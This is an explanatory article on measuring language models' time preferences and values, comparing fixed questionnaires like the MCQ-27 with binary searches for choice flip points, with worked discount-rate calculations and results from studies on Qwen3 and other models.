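# Finding where a language model's choices flip: decision-boundary methods and what they show about its preferences

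## Background: choices, preferences and indifference points

A decision-boundary method measures how much a language model values one thing relative to another. The experimenter offers the model two options, then gradually improves one of them, usually by raising a sum of money, until the model's pick changes. The value at which the pick changes is the boundary, or flip point. A conventional questionnaire instead has a fixed list of choices, and the experimenter only records which option the model picks each time.

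Both techniques come from research on people, in which psychologists and economists infer from choices how someone weighs money against delay. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) applied both to language models in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They did so because developers increasingly let models make decisions that trade a near-term gain against a long-term consequence, and little is known about how models make these trade-offs.

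### Putting a choice to a model

A forced choice is a question that makes the model pick one of the listed options, usually one of two. An example is "$31 today or $85 in 7 days? Answer NOW or LATER". The format doesn't let the model call the options equal or say that its choice depends on other facts, such as when the rent is due.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a separate rule turns those probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the answer can vary from run to run. If the model gives NOW a probability of 60% and LATER 40%, greedy decoding produces NOW every time, while sampling produces LATER in about 40 of 100 runs.

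As the later sum rises, the probability of LATER may increase gradually from 40% to 60%, but the greedy answer switches from NOW to LATER once that probability passes 50%. A sharp flip under greedy decoding is therefore not evidence of a sharp preference on its own.

The experimenter also decides whether the model answers immediately or writes out some reasoning first (chain of thought). Each token depends on the text before it, so the written reasoning can change the final answer, and a result from one condition may not hold in the other. Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran their choices under both conditions.

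### When choices express a preference

A single choice reveals very little about a chooser's preferences. Economists treat a set of choices as expressing a preference only if the choices are consistent, and they usually start with two conditions. Completeness means that the chooser can rank any two options as better, worse or equally good. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

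A model that picks a mug over a pen, the pen over a notebook and the mug over the notebook makes transitive choices. An observer can then assign 3 to the mug, 2 to the pen and 1 to the notebook, and the model will always pick the object with the higher number. This assignment is a utility function. It summarises the model's choices but doesn't imply that the model computes anything like it. If the model instead picks the notebook over the mug, no numbers will work, because the mug's number would have to be both higher and lower than the notebook's.

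Forced choice makes a model's preferences look complete, because the model has to pick an option from every pair even if it has no preference between them. Choosing by coin flip would also produce a ranking of every pair.

The search for a flip point depends most on a further condition, monotonicity, which means that improving an option never makes the model less likely to choose it. In *How to measure time preferences*, Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues (2013) give an example of a person violating this condition by choosing $475 in a year over $300 today, but then choosing $300 today over $900 in a year. They interpret this pattern as a sign of inattention. If choices can reverse like this, there may be no single point at which the chooser switches.

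The numbers 3, 2 and 1 record only an order. The numbers 300, 2 and 1 would predict the same picks, so choices among the three objects cannot show how much more the mug is worth than the pen. To measure that, the experimenter needs something that comes in amounts, such as money. The experimenter can offer the mug against the pen plus $1, then the pen plus $2, and so on, until the pick switches from the mug to the pen plus money. The amount added at that point gives the difference in dollars.

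### The indifference point and the discount rate

The indifference point is the value at which a chooser rates two options as equally good. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from choices. In another example from Hardisty and colleagues, a person prefers $10 now to $11 in a year, but prefers $12 in a year to $10 now. The indifference point must lie between $11 and $12, and the researchers take the midpoint, $11.50. A boundary found in a language model is also an estimate, because the true value could lie anywhere between the last offer the model refused and the first it accepted.

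Researchers usually convert an indifference point into a discount rate, a number for how fast a reward loses value with delay. The conversion needs a formula, and the common one in psychology is the hyperbola that Hardisty and colleagues credit to the psychologist James Mazur's work of 1987:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the later sum, D the delay, V what the later sum is worth now, and k the discount rate. A higher k means less patience. At the indifference point V equals the sum on offer today, so:

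sum now = later sum/(1 + kD)

1 + kD = later sum/sum now

k = (later sum/sum now − 1)/D

Suppose the choice is between $31 today and $85 in 7 days. Dividing 85 by 31 gives about 2.74, and subtracting 1 and then dividing by 7 gives a k of about 0.25 per day. Someone with that k would be indifferent between the two rewards. A less patient person would take the $31, and a more patient person would wait. A reward loses half its value at a delay of 1/k, which is four days when k is 0.25.

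The choice of formula affects the result. Economists have traditionally used an exponential, V = Ae^(−kD), in which value falls by the same proportion in every period. The $11.50 above gives a yearly rate of 14% on the exponential and 15% on the hyperbola, but the difference between the curves grows over longer stretches. If someone is indifferent between $31 today and $85 in a week, then $85 in four weeks is worth about $11 today on the hyperbola and about $1.50 on the exponential. Hardisty and colleagues treat the exponential as an account of how a rational person ought to discount and the hyperbola as a description of how people do, and report that the hyperbola often fits the data somewhat better. Rios-Sialer and colleagues point out that whether it fits language models is an open question. A model's k is therefore its flip point converted to a rate using an assumed curve.

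An indifference point does not isolate patience either. Yamamoto, McDonald and Read (2025), in *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?*, describe a person who is indifferent between 100 grams of chocolate now and 200 grams in a year. The person may require twice as much partly because the second 100 grams gives less pleasure than the first. Small sums of money largely avoid this problem, which is partly why researchers use them so often.

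### The MCQ-27

The best-known instrument for estimating k is the 27-item Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ-27). In *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999) asked 56 people addicted to heroin and 60 controls of similar age to choose between a smaller amount now ($11 to $80) and a larger amount ($25 to $85) after a delay of one week to six months. Participants had a one-in-six chance of receiving what they had chosen on one randomly selected item, which gave them some reason to answer honestly. The heroin group's average discount rate was twice that of the controls, roughly 0.025 compared with 0.013. At those rates, $100 a month away was worth about $57 today to the heroin group and $72 to the controls.

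According to Kaplan's *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire*, the items cover nine levels of k, with a small, a medium and a large reward at each level. Taking the money now implies that the respondent's k is higher than the item's, and waiting implies that it is lower. To score the whole set, the researcher tries candidate values of k, counts how many answers each would have predicted, and keeps the value that predicts the most. If several values tie, the researcher can take their geometric mean, an average suited to quantities that span several orders of magnitude. This is the rule in *Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ)*, part of the documentation for the clinical testing program CamCOPS.

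Four of the items, with two invented respondents, show how this works.

| Today | Later | Delay | k at indifference | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $54 | $55 | 117 days | 0.00016 | today | today |
| $80 | $85 | 157 days | 0.0004 | today | later |
| $41 | $75 | 20 days | 0.041 | later | today |
| $31 | $85 | 7 days | 0.25 | later | later |

Respondent A switches once, between k = 0.0004 and k = 0.041. Any k in that range predicts all four of A's answers, and A's score is the geometric mean of its two ends, 0.004. Respondent B switches back and forth. A k between 0.00016 and 0.0004 predicts three of B's four answers, and so does a k between 0.041 and 0.25. B's score is the geometric mean of these tied values, 0.005, which predicts only two of the answers. The two scores are almost the same, even though only A has a clear switching point.

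Using only four items exaggerates the problem, but that problem is why researchers report a consistency figure alongside k. Kaplan defines consistency as the proportion of choices that agree with the estimated k, and advises caution when it is low. The questionnaire also covers only a limited range of k. A respondent who takes the money today on every item gets the highest k it tests, about 0.25, even if no sum could persuade them to wait.

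### Four ways to find an indifference point in people

The simplest procedure is a price list, a column of choices in which one option improves from row to row. The usual reference is Coller and Williams's *Eliciting Individual Discount Rates* (1999). Their design repeats one question with different values of x. Science of Behavior Change's *Multiple Price List* (2017) gives the question as a choice between $100 today and $100 + x tomorrow. A person who takes the $100 today has a discount rate above x% per day, and anyone else has a rate of x% or less. When the rows are ordered by rising x, the person's rate lies between the x% values of the two rows where their choice switches.

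The bracket can be wide. One list in *How to measure time preferences* pairs $300 now with $250, $475, $900 and $1,750 in ten years, among other sums. Someone who prefers the $300 to $900 but not to $1,750 has a yearly k between 0.20 and 0.48. The order of a list can also change people's answers. Hardisty and colleagues describe experiments by Robles and others in which people were more patient when the sums available now ran from high to low than when they ran from low to high.

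In a staircase procedure, each question depends on the previous answer. Cornsweet (1962) explains it with a hearing test in *The Staircase-Method in Psychophysics*. The experimenter plays a click, then makes the next one softer if the listener heard it and louder if not. Eventually the loudness hovers around the listener's threshold, the faintest click they can detect, and the average of the later trials is the estimate. Nearly every trial is close to the threshold, so the method needs far fewer trials than the alternatives. But listeners soon work out the procedure. Cornsweet observes that after four "no" answers in a row, a person no longer judges the next click by their original standard. The remedy is to run two staircases at once and switch between them at random.

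Experiments with money often apply the same idea by adjusting an amount. Madden, Petry and colleagues fixed the later reward at $1,000 and adjusted the immediate sum until choices showed indifference, then repeated this at seven delays from one week to 25 years. The fastest variant is a halving search, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues use on language models. The experimenter asks about the midpoint of the range, discards the half that the answer rules out, and repeats. Nine questions narrow a range of $512 to one dollar. However, if a careless answer leads the search to discard the wrong half, it never returns to that half, whereas a staircase can recover.

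Another approach gives up on chasing the switch. The experimenter fixes a grid of values in advance, asks about each one many times, and plots how often the person picks the improving option. The points usually trace an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, describe how to fit such a curve to judgements of perception. Three of its features carry over to preferences:

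- The threshold is the value at the curve's midpoint. In a choice between two options, that is the estimate of the indifference point.
- The slope shows how abruptly picks change around the threshold.
- The lapse rate is the share of answers that go wrong however obvious the choice, because the person blinked or pressed the wrong key.

Leaving out the lapse rate can badly distort the estimated slope. In an example from Wichmann and Hill, an observer completes six blocks of 50 trials and makes one slip, on the last trial, at the easiest level. If the fit doesn't allow for lapses, this slip cuts the slope almost in half, from 1.045 to 0.560. With a small lapse rate included, the slope stays at 1.062.

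The gradual middle of the curve has more than one possible explanation. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) shows mathematically that a chooser with a definite cutoff produces an S-shaped curve when telling neighbouring values apart takes effort. A gradual switch may therefore reflect difficulty in judging the options rather than vague preferences. For a language model, the curve appears only if the experimenter samples answers, varies the wording or reads the token probabilities, because greedy answers to a single wording can show only jumps.

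In the last procedure, known as matching, researchers ask people for their indifference point directly instead of offering them choices. For example, "How much would you have to receive in ten years for it to be as attractive as $300 now?" Richard Thaler's *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* (1981) is an early example of this method. One question replaces a whole list of choices, without suggesting which sums are reasonable. But people often struggle to understand indifference and to come up with a figure unprompted.

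These procedures don't agree as well as they would if each person had a fixed discount rate. Several studies that Hardisty and colleagues review found lower discount rates with matching than with choices. One suggested reason is that people who are offered a choice between money now and more money later infer that they ought to discount, since otherwise there would be no point in asking. Hardisty and colleagues also compared matching, a fixed list and a staircase in a study that began with 516 participants. The staircase had no consistent advantage over the list. Answers from matching fitted the hyperbola better, but the choice-based methods better predicted who smoked and who paid off their credit cards.

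## The case for fixed questionnaires, and what they leave out

Different procedures can give different discount rates for the same people, so a researcher who wants to compare respondents has good reason to ask them all the same questions. This is the basic argument for fixed questionnaires, and it applies to language models too.

### What fixed items offer

A k of 0.01 means little by itself, but if it comes from the MCQ-27, a researcher can compare it with the averages that Kirby, Petry and Bickel reported for heroin users and controls. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could compare models with people in this way only because both had answered the same 27 items. According to the MCQ-27 *Protocol* in the PhenX Toolkit, a catalogue of standard research measures, people's scores stay stable over time and correlate at 0.82 with those from computerised tasks. People also give much the same answers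 whether the rewards are hypothetical or real, which is convenient for research on models, because the rewards offered to a model are hypothetical.

Asking every model the same questions also makes the models comparable. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), researchers gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models. A single component (a weighted combination of the scores) accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models. This kind of analysis needs every model to answer every item, but in a halving search, two models that answer the first question differently get different questions from then on.

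Fixed items also require fewer prompts than a search does. The MCQ-27 takes 27 prompts, and the researcher can send them all at once. Using nine questions to search for each item's flip point would take 243 prompts, most of which would depend on an earlier answer.

A fixed questionnaire also gives the researcher less room to steer the result. A researcher running a search must choose the range, the starting point and the quantity to vary. Kirby and colleagues made the equivalent decisions for the MCQ-27 in the 1990s, before any of these models existed. The researcher still chooses the wording of the prompt around the items, which matters a great deal.

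### What researchers claim to measure

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) is a systematic review of research that tests models' personality, values, morality, opinions, cognitive biases and social behaviour. Some people conclude from such tests only that a model tends to give certain answers to certain questions. Others make the stronger claim that the score describes a disposition that also shows in the model's other behaviour. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know whether the stronger claim is true.

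*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) sets an explicit standard for measuring a model's traits with questionnaires. A trait counts as measured only if the model's answers pass every test of reliability (the measurement is consistent) and construct validity (it measures what it is supposed to). For validity, the scores must agree with other measures of the same trait, stay distinct from measures of different traits, and relate to outcomes the trait should affect.

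Models have had mixed results against standards like this. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites earlier work in which 6 of 12 models were acceptably reliable, and other work in which 8 of 18 showed high reliability and validity on a personality test.

### One answer gives one side of the boundary

Suppose a model picks $85 in 7 days over $31 today. This choice shows only that its k is below about 0.25. A model with a k of 0.0001 would value the delayed $85 at $84.94 today, and one with a k of 0.2 would value it at $35.42. Both values are above $31, so both models would wait. But the first model would give up the $31 for anything above $31.02 in a week, while the second would need more than $74.40. The item can't distinguish them because $85 is the only delayed amount it offers.

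The other 26 items narrow the estimate of k, but a consistent respondent's k could still lie anywhere between two neighbouring levels. The MCQ-27 has nine levels, each about two and a half times the one below it. Models with a k of 0.017 and 0.040 would answer all 27 items identically, although one discounts more than twice as steeply as the other. That is roughly the difference between heroin users and controls. Averaging over 56 people can detect a difference of that size, but averaging can't help with a single model under greedy decoding because it gives only one set of answers.

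The PhenX Toolkit entry also warns that the questionnaire's range is too limited to tell very impulsive people apart. *Temporal distortion may mediate the association between problematic mobile gaming* describes an extended version, the MCQ-36, which adds nine items with k values up to 4.0. At a k of 4.0, a reward loses half its value in six hours. The added items make it much easier to tell impulsive people apart, but if a model takes the money today on all 36 items, its answers still don't put an upper limit on its k.

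### A perfect score without a discount rate

So far the respondent has had a discount rate that the questionnaire measures too coarsely, but a model may not have one at all. For example, it might ignore the length of the delay and wait whenever the later sum is at least double the sum today. It would then take $100 now over $190 tomorrow, but wait 50 years for $200.

Its flip point is always at twice the immediate sum, so the formula for k reduces to:

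k = (2 − 1)/D = 1/D

When the model chooses between $31 today and a larger sum in 7 days, its choice flips at $62, which implies a k of 1/7, or 0.143. When it chooses between $47 today and a larger sum in 160 days, its choice flips at $94, which implies a k of 1/160, or 0.00625. The two flip points give estimates that differ by a factor of 23, which shows that no single k describes this model.

The MCQ-27 gives no such warning. In the PhenX Toolkit's list of items, the later sum is at least double the immediate one on six items: the three with a k of 0.10 and the three with a k of 0.25. The model chooses the later sum on those six and the money today on the other 21. Any k between 0.041 and 0.10 predicts all 27 answers, so the standard scoring gives the model a k of 0.064, the geometric mean of those two values, and a perfect consistency score. On the human scale, this would make the model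 more than twice as impatient as the average heroin user in the 1999 study, although time plays no part in its choices.

Other rules unrelated to discounting do just as well. The table compares three of them with a respondent who discounts hyperbolically.

| How the respondent chooses | Items on which it waits | Estimated k | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts hyperbolically, k = 0.05 | 6 | 0.064 | 100% |
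| Waits if the later sum is at least double | the same 6 | 0.064 | 100% |
| Waits if the later sum is at least 25% larger | 15 | 0.0039 | 100% |
| Waits if the delay is 30 days or less | 12 | 0.0098 | 100% |

The respondent in the last row ignores the money altogether, and its score is not far from the 0.013 of Kirby's controls.

These rules work because the delay and the ratio of the two sums change together across the questionnaire. On the items with the lowest k, the later sum is only 2–3% larger and the delay is 117 to 186 days. On those with the highest k, it is about 2.7 times as large and the delay is a week. Sorting the items by ratio therefore puts the nine levels in the same order as sorting by k, with no overlap between levels. Someone who looks only at the ratio will usually appear to be a consistent discounter.

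The usual safeguards don't catch this. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* describes a rule that excludes anyone whose consistency is below 80%, but every respondent in the table reaches 100%. According to CamCOPS, scoring by regression can return a negative k for inconsistent choosers. A researcher would notice that, but these respondents are all consistent.

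A more cautious score, the proportion of items on which the respondent waits, avoids the false claim but doesn't solve the problem. Myerson, Baumann and Green (2014), in *Discounting of Delayed Rewards*, scored 111 people's answers in this way and two others, and their results support the proportion as a measure of how much people discount. It doesn't depend on a particular discount curve. But the doubling model and the respondent with a true k of 0.05 would both score 22%, even though the model would need $94 to give up $47 today for 160 days and the respondent would need $423.

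### Whether questionnaire answers match everyday ones

The discounting example concerns what can be inferred from a model's answers. Other studies compare a model's questionnaire answers with what it writes in ordinary use. Many of these studies cover values and opinions, where there is usually no sum of money to vary.

In an influential early study, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models the Political Compass Test, which asks respondents to agree or disagree with 62 propositions and offers no neutral option. Of 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models, 10 used prompts that made the model choose. When Röttger and colleagues did not require a choice, none of their 10 models gave a usable answer to more than 76% of the propositions, and four gave no usable answers.

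Röttger and colleagues then varied the wording for the two most compliant models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. Across ten near-identical phrasings, Mistral 7B contradicted itself on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. When they asked for a blog post or an opinion piece instead, the majority position changed from agreement to disagreement on 23 propositions for Mistral 7B and 19 for GPT-3.5, about one in three. They concluded that researchers should make only local claims, limited to the setting they tested. The models dated from 2023, and Röttger and colleagues thought later ones might be more stable.

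Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, ran a more controlled comparison on eight open models from four families. They gave each model two versions of a values questionnaire (PVQ, with 40 and 21 items) and of a personality questionnaire (BFI, with 44 and 10 items). For everyday behaviour they used *Value Portrait* (2025), a dataset of 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice columns, with five possible responses to each. Ratings from 681 people had established which values and traits each response expresses. Song and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to each response, then ranked the values and traits by the probability of the responses that express them.

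They compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Rankings compared | Values | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Everyday responses and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Everyday responses and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

On average, the questionnaires agree with each other far better than with the everyday responses, but single models vary widely, partly because there are only five traits to rank. For the largest Qwen3 model, the everyday ranking of traits correlates at 0.90 with the long personality questionnaire and at 0.05 with the short one.

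One possible explanation is that the models can identify which trait or value a questionnaire item measures. "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness, unlike an everyday dilemma about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly film night. When the models were asked whether an item measured a given trait or value, their average scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 across the four questionnaires, where 1 is perfect, but averaged only 0.09 for the everyday items.

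Song and colleagues tested this explanation by rewriting the items. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The trait being measured explained 49% of the variation in the models' answers to the original personality items and 24% for the rewritten ones. For values the drop was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and could be due to chance. The rewriting also brought the questionnaire answers somewhat closer to the everyday responses. Published questions therefore allow comparison with humans, but a model can recognise them and may give the answers expected of a well-behaved assistant.

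The everyday measure has its own weaknesses. It uses responses written by people or other models, and the probability of a long passage depends heavily on its length and phrasing, which could hide any effect of values. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with probabilities adjusted for length, and the gap remained. They also found that people's questionnaire profiles predicted which everyday responses they identified with, which makes it harder to dismiss the low correlations as a comparison of unrelated things.

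### Three ways of reading a value

Even with the question fixed, the researcher has to decide how to read the model's answer. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared three common methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of public attitudes:

- Token likelihood compares the probabilities of the option labels, such as "A" and "B", as the next token.
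- Sequence perplexity compares how probable the model finds each complete answer, such as "A. Strongly agree".
- Text generation samples written answers, ten per question in this study, and counts how often each option appears.

Shen and colleagues changed the instructions, reversed the order of the option labels and replaced letters with numbers. These changes don't alter the meaning of a question, but all three methods gave noticeably different results after them. Sequence perplexity was the most stable overall, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. Some models also put more probability on "A" with a space in front of it than on "A" without one. The choice of which token to read could matter as much as the choice of method, and could change the selected answer on more than half of the questions.

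Shen and colleagues point out that a method that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but useless. They therefore also tested whether the measured values responded to context. For example, telling a model that it was answering as someone from Egypt or Mexico generally moved its answers closer to that country's survey results. For several models, however, the change showed up in the probabilities but hardly at all in the generated text.

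The researchers also compared the values with the model's ratings of concrete actions. In one scenario, a spouse suggests moving elderly parents into the couple's home, and the model rates both agreeing and looking for assisted living nearby. Correlations between values and ratings were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, although they reached about 0.4 for two Qwen models when the researchers used generated text. Even at 0.3, the measured value accounts for only 9% of the variation in the ratings, which are themselves only indirect evidence of how the model would act.

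It would be unfair to expect questionnaires to predict models' behaviour perfectly, since they don't predict people's behaviour perfectly either. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) examines whether the gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour comes from the models or from the use of broad personality questionnaires, which have limited power to predict behaviour in people. Questionnaires about specific intentions predict people's behaviour better, with a correlation of about 0.47. Most of the correlations in Shen and colleagues' study are still below this fairer standard.

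### What better items can repair

Defenders of fixed questionnaires can reply that many of these faults belong to particular items, and that researchers can write better ones. This is correct for the doubling model, which ignores delay, because researchers can expose the problem by varying the delay and the ratio independently. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) does this with a fixed grid of 8 ratios, 12 delays and 8 scales of money, or 768 questions for each condition. For a given ratio and scale, the doubling model would give the same answer at all 12 delays, making its indifference to time obvious. The prompts also ask for advice about an offer the user has received, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. But the human results for the MCQ-27 don't carry over to a new set of items, so the revised questionnaire loses one of its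 main advantages.

Repeating and paraphrasing questions helps with noise in a model's answers. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), models playing 75 personas answered a personality questionnaire five times in shuffled form. Of 9,000 scores, 61% were identical across all five runs. However, repetition alone can mislead. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four small models each question ten times. Mistral-7B never changed an answer on the PVQ-40 questionnaire. When the researchers introduced paraphrases, spelling mistakes and altered options, it kept its original answer only 20.51% of the time. Random picks on the questionnaire's six-point scale would have matched about 17% of the time.

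Sampling too few answers can also miss options the model would sometimes choose. Shen and colleagues calculate that with five samples at a common setting, an option the model gives a 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing. A careful study therefore needs many samples of many paraphrases, which removes much of the questionnaire's cost advantage.

More careful design doesn't guarantee that the answers predict behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 240-item questionnaire built specifically for language models. It gave stable, reliable scores on five factors, but four of them predicted neither how people perceived the models' behaviour nor objective measures of it. Verbosity was a partial exception. The sample of 25 models, many of them related, is small, but the result weakens the hope that better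 wording will be enough. Flip points have the same problem, since they also come from artificial forced choices.

No repair can show how far an item is from the boundary. If a model waits for $85 in 100 out of 100 samples, its flip point could be $84 or $32. A more even split, such as 70 out of 100, suggests that the boundary is fairly near, but a researcher can't convert that into dollars without knowing how quickly the model's choices change as the sum changes. The only way to find out is to ask about other sums. If the researcher fixes those sums in advance, as on the grid, the answers will locate the boundary only to within the gap between two neighboring sums, or not at all if it lies outside the range tested.

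## The case for searching for the boundary

A researcher who fixes the sums of money in advance has to guess where the boundary lies. A boundary search removes most of the guesswork because it uses each answer to choose the next sum. It also returns the amount at which the model's choice flips, which is more informative than a yes or a no.

Finding the amount at which a model's choice flips can reveal differences that a single fixed question would miss. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) had six models act as a user's assistant and decide whether the user should wait longer for an appointment in return for money. They varied the amount and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash began to accept a 60-minute wait at about €0.20 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about €11.09, with the other four models in between. All six would probably accept €15, so asking only about €15 would miss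 this 55-fold difference.

The amount at which a model switches also shows how large an effect is. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach on five newer models and changed only the user's country. For a one-hour delay, GLM-5.2 switched at an average of $6.30 for users in European countries and $1.10 for users in African ones. One fixed offer might show that the model treats the two groups differently, but not by how much.

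Rios-Sialer and colleagues make the most direct case for searching for the boundary, because they tested the same models with both a questionnaire and a boundary search. They call their procedure the decision boundary method.

### From a questionnaire item to a flip point

The method turns each of the 27 items of the MCQ-27 into a separate search:

1. Keep the item's sum now and its delay.
2. Vary the later sum by binary search (a halving search), for up to 20 steps and up to 20 times the sum now.
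3. Record the later sum at which the model's answer flips.
4. Convert the flip to a discount rate k, using the hyperbola.
5. Keep a log of every sum and every answer.

If the search finds no flip, the researchers record "no boundary found". This is a censored trial.

In one search, Qwen3-4B chose between $47 today and a larger sum in 160 days. It answered NOW at $924 and LATER at $925. The cap on this item is $940. If the range starts at $47, halving it in whole dollars would reach this flip in ten questions. The model would refuse $493, $716, $828, $884 and $912, accept $926, refuse $919, $922 and $924, and accept $925. The flip then gives the discount rate:

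k = (925/47 − 1)/160 ≈ 0.117

The questionnaire offers $50 on this item, so it would have shown only that k was above 0.0004. The search found the flip at a k almost 300 times as high.

Twenty steps are more than enough for whole dollars, since the widest range on the questionnaire, $80 to $1,600, needs 11 halvings. The practical limit on the search is the cap on the sum.

A search would also expose the doubling model, which ignores delay but gets a perfect consistency score on the questionnaire.

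### Opposite results from the same items

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, under greedy decoding. Each model answered as one of two personas described in the prompt. The default persona is a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. The heroin persona is a 36-year-old who has used heroin for about eight years and is receiving counselling and medication as an outpatient. These details match the heroin group in the 1999 study by Kirby and colleagues.

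In the direct condition the model replied with one word, "now" or "later". In the reasoning condition it could write up to 200 tokens, briefly discussing the choice before giving its answer. Two models, two personas and two ways of answering make eight conditions.

The questionnaire scores come from direct answers. The researchers also gave the questionnaire to a Gemini and a Claude model.

| Respondent | k | Consistency |
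|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, default persona | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin persona | 0.0041 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B, default persona | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin persona | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 96% |
| Human heroin users | 0.025 | 94% |

By this measure, every model is far more patient than people. The heroin persona raises k by a factor of about 1.6 in both Qwen models, close to the twofold difference between the human groups.

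The search gives a very different picture.

| Model | Persona | Answer | Boundaries found (of 27) | Mean k | Median k | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | default | direct | 26 | 0.076 | 0.018 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-4B | heroin | direct | 24 | 0.088 | 0.033 | 1.249 |
| Qwen3-4B | default | reasoning | 10 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3-4B | heroin | reasoning | 3 | 0.226 | 0.117 | 0.511 |
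| Qwen3-8B | default | direct | 8 | 0.084 | 0.057 | 0.222 |
| Qwen3-8B | heroin | direct | 9 | 0.039 | 0.002 | 0.252 |
| Qwen3-8B | default | reasoning | 12 | 0.086 | 0.046 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3-8B | heroin | reasoning | 13 | 0.051 | 0.012 | 0.238 |

All eight means exceed the human heroin users' 0.025, and six of the eight medians exceed the controls' 0.013. So models that look exceptionally patient on the questionnaire look impatient in the search, even though both use the same items.

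Some individual answers are hard to defend as preferences of any kind. With the default persona and reasoning, Qwen3-4B took $31 today over $85 in a week, explaining that inflation might reduce the value of the later sum. It still took the $31 when the search raised the later sum to its cap of $620. The questionnaire would have shown only that the discount rate k was above 0.25 on this item. Refusing $620 means k is above 2.7, and at 2.7 a reward loses half its value in about nine hours.

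Reasoning had opposite effects on the number of boundaries in the two models. In Qwen3-4B, it cut the number from 26 to 10 with the default persona and from 24 to 3 with the heroin persona. The model kept repeating stock phrases about immediate access to money, regardless of the later sum. In Qwen3-8B, reasoning raised the number from 8 to 12 and from 9 to 13, respectively. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute this to the larger model weighing the options more carefully.

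When given the heroin persona and allowed to reason, Qwen3-8B chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original items. It often presented waiting as good practice for recovery. The researchers call this paradoxical, since heroin users in the human study were less patient than the controls. But a sentence in the prompt places the persona in treatment, which gave the model some reason to bring up recovery. Removing that sentence would show how much it contributes. The same persona also chose $69 today over $1,380 in 91 days, and gave both buying drugs and avoiding relapse as reasons.

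In other cases the answer contradicts the reasoning before it. Qwen3-4B, with the heroin persona, wrote that it would prefer $14 today to $280 in 19 days, and then answered LATER. The flip between $924 and $925 is another example. At both amounts the model argued, in almost the same words, for taking the $47 today, but at $925 it answered LATER.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude from these results that the models show extreme and inconsistent present bias (a pull towards immediate rewards) once a search goes beyond the questionnaire. They also conclude that the models lack the stable, coherent preferences people have when they discount the future. They limit these conclusions to the Qwen3 family and note that sampled answers might give different results. Both personas are human characters, so the boundaries describe how the models play those characters, which may differ from how they choose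 as assistants.

### What a one-dollar flip shows

Every successful whole-dollar search under greedy decoding ends with two neighbouring sums that get opposite answers, because that is when the search stops. Rios-Sialer and colleagues count it as a sign of incoherence that a $1 change can reverse a model's answer, but a perfectly coherent rule can produce the same reversal. A calculator that applied the hyperbola with a k of 0.05 would rank $31 today above $41 in a week but below $42 in a week.

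Greedy decoding also hides how consistently the model gives the same answer on either side of the flip, so the researcher has to sample several answers at each amount or read the token probabilities. Cedro and colleagues sampled five answers at each of 100 amounts from €0.10 to €1,000, fitted an S-shaped curve, and took the amount at which acceptance reached 50% as the flip point. They then refitted the curve to 2,000 random resamples of the answers to see how much the estimate varied. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 60-minute wait, the estimate was €11.09, with a standard deviation of €0.70.

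That procedure uses amounts roughly 10% apart and takes 500 answers to find one boundary, compared with about ten for a halving search. It would need fewer answers if it used a halving search to find where the choice flips and then sampled only around that point.

The reasoning at $924 and $925 is a more serious problem than the $1 gap, because the argument stays the same while the answer changes, so it can't explain the flip. With only three boundaries in that condition, one unexplained LATER also strongly affects the averages. A researcher could have independent readers label which option each piece of reasoning supports, then report separately the flips where the label and the answer disagree.

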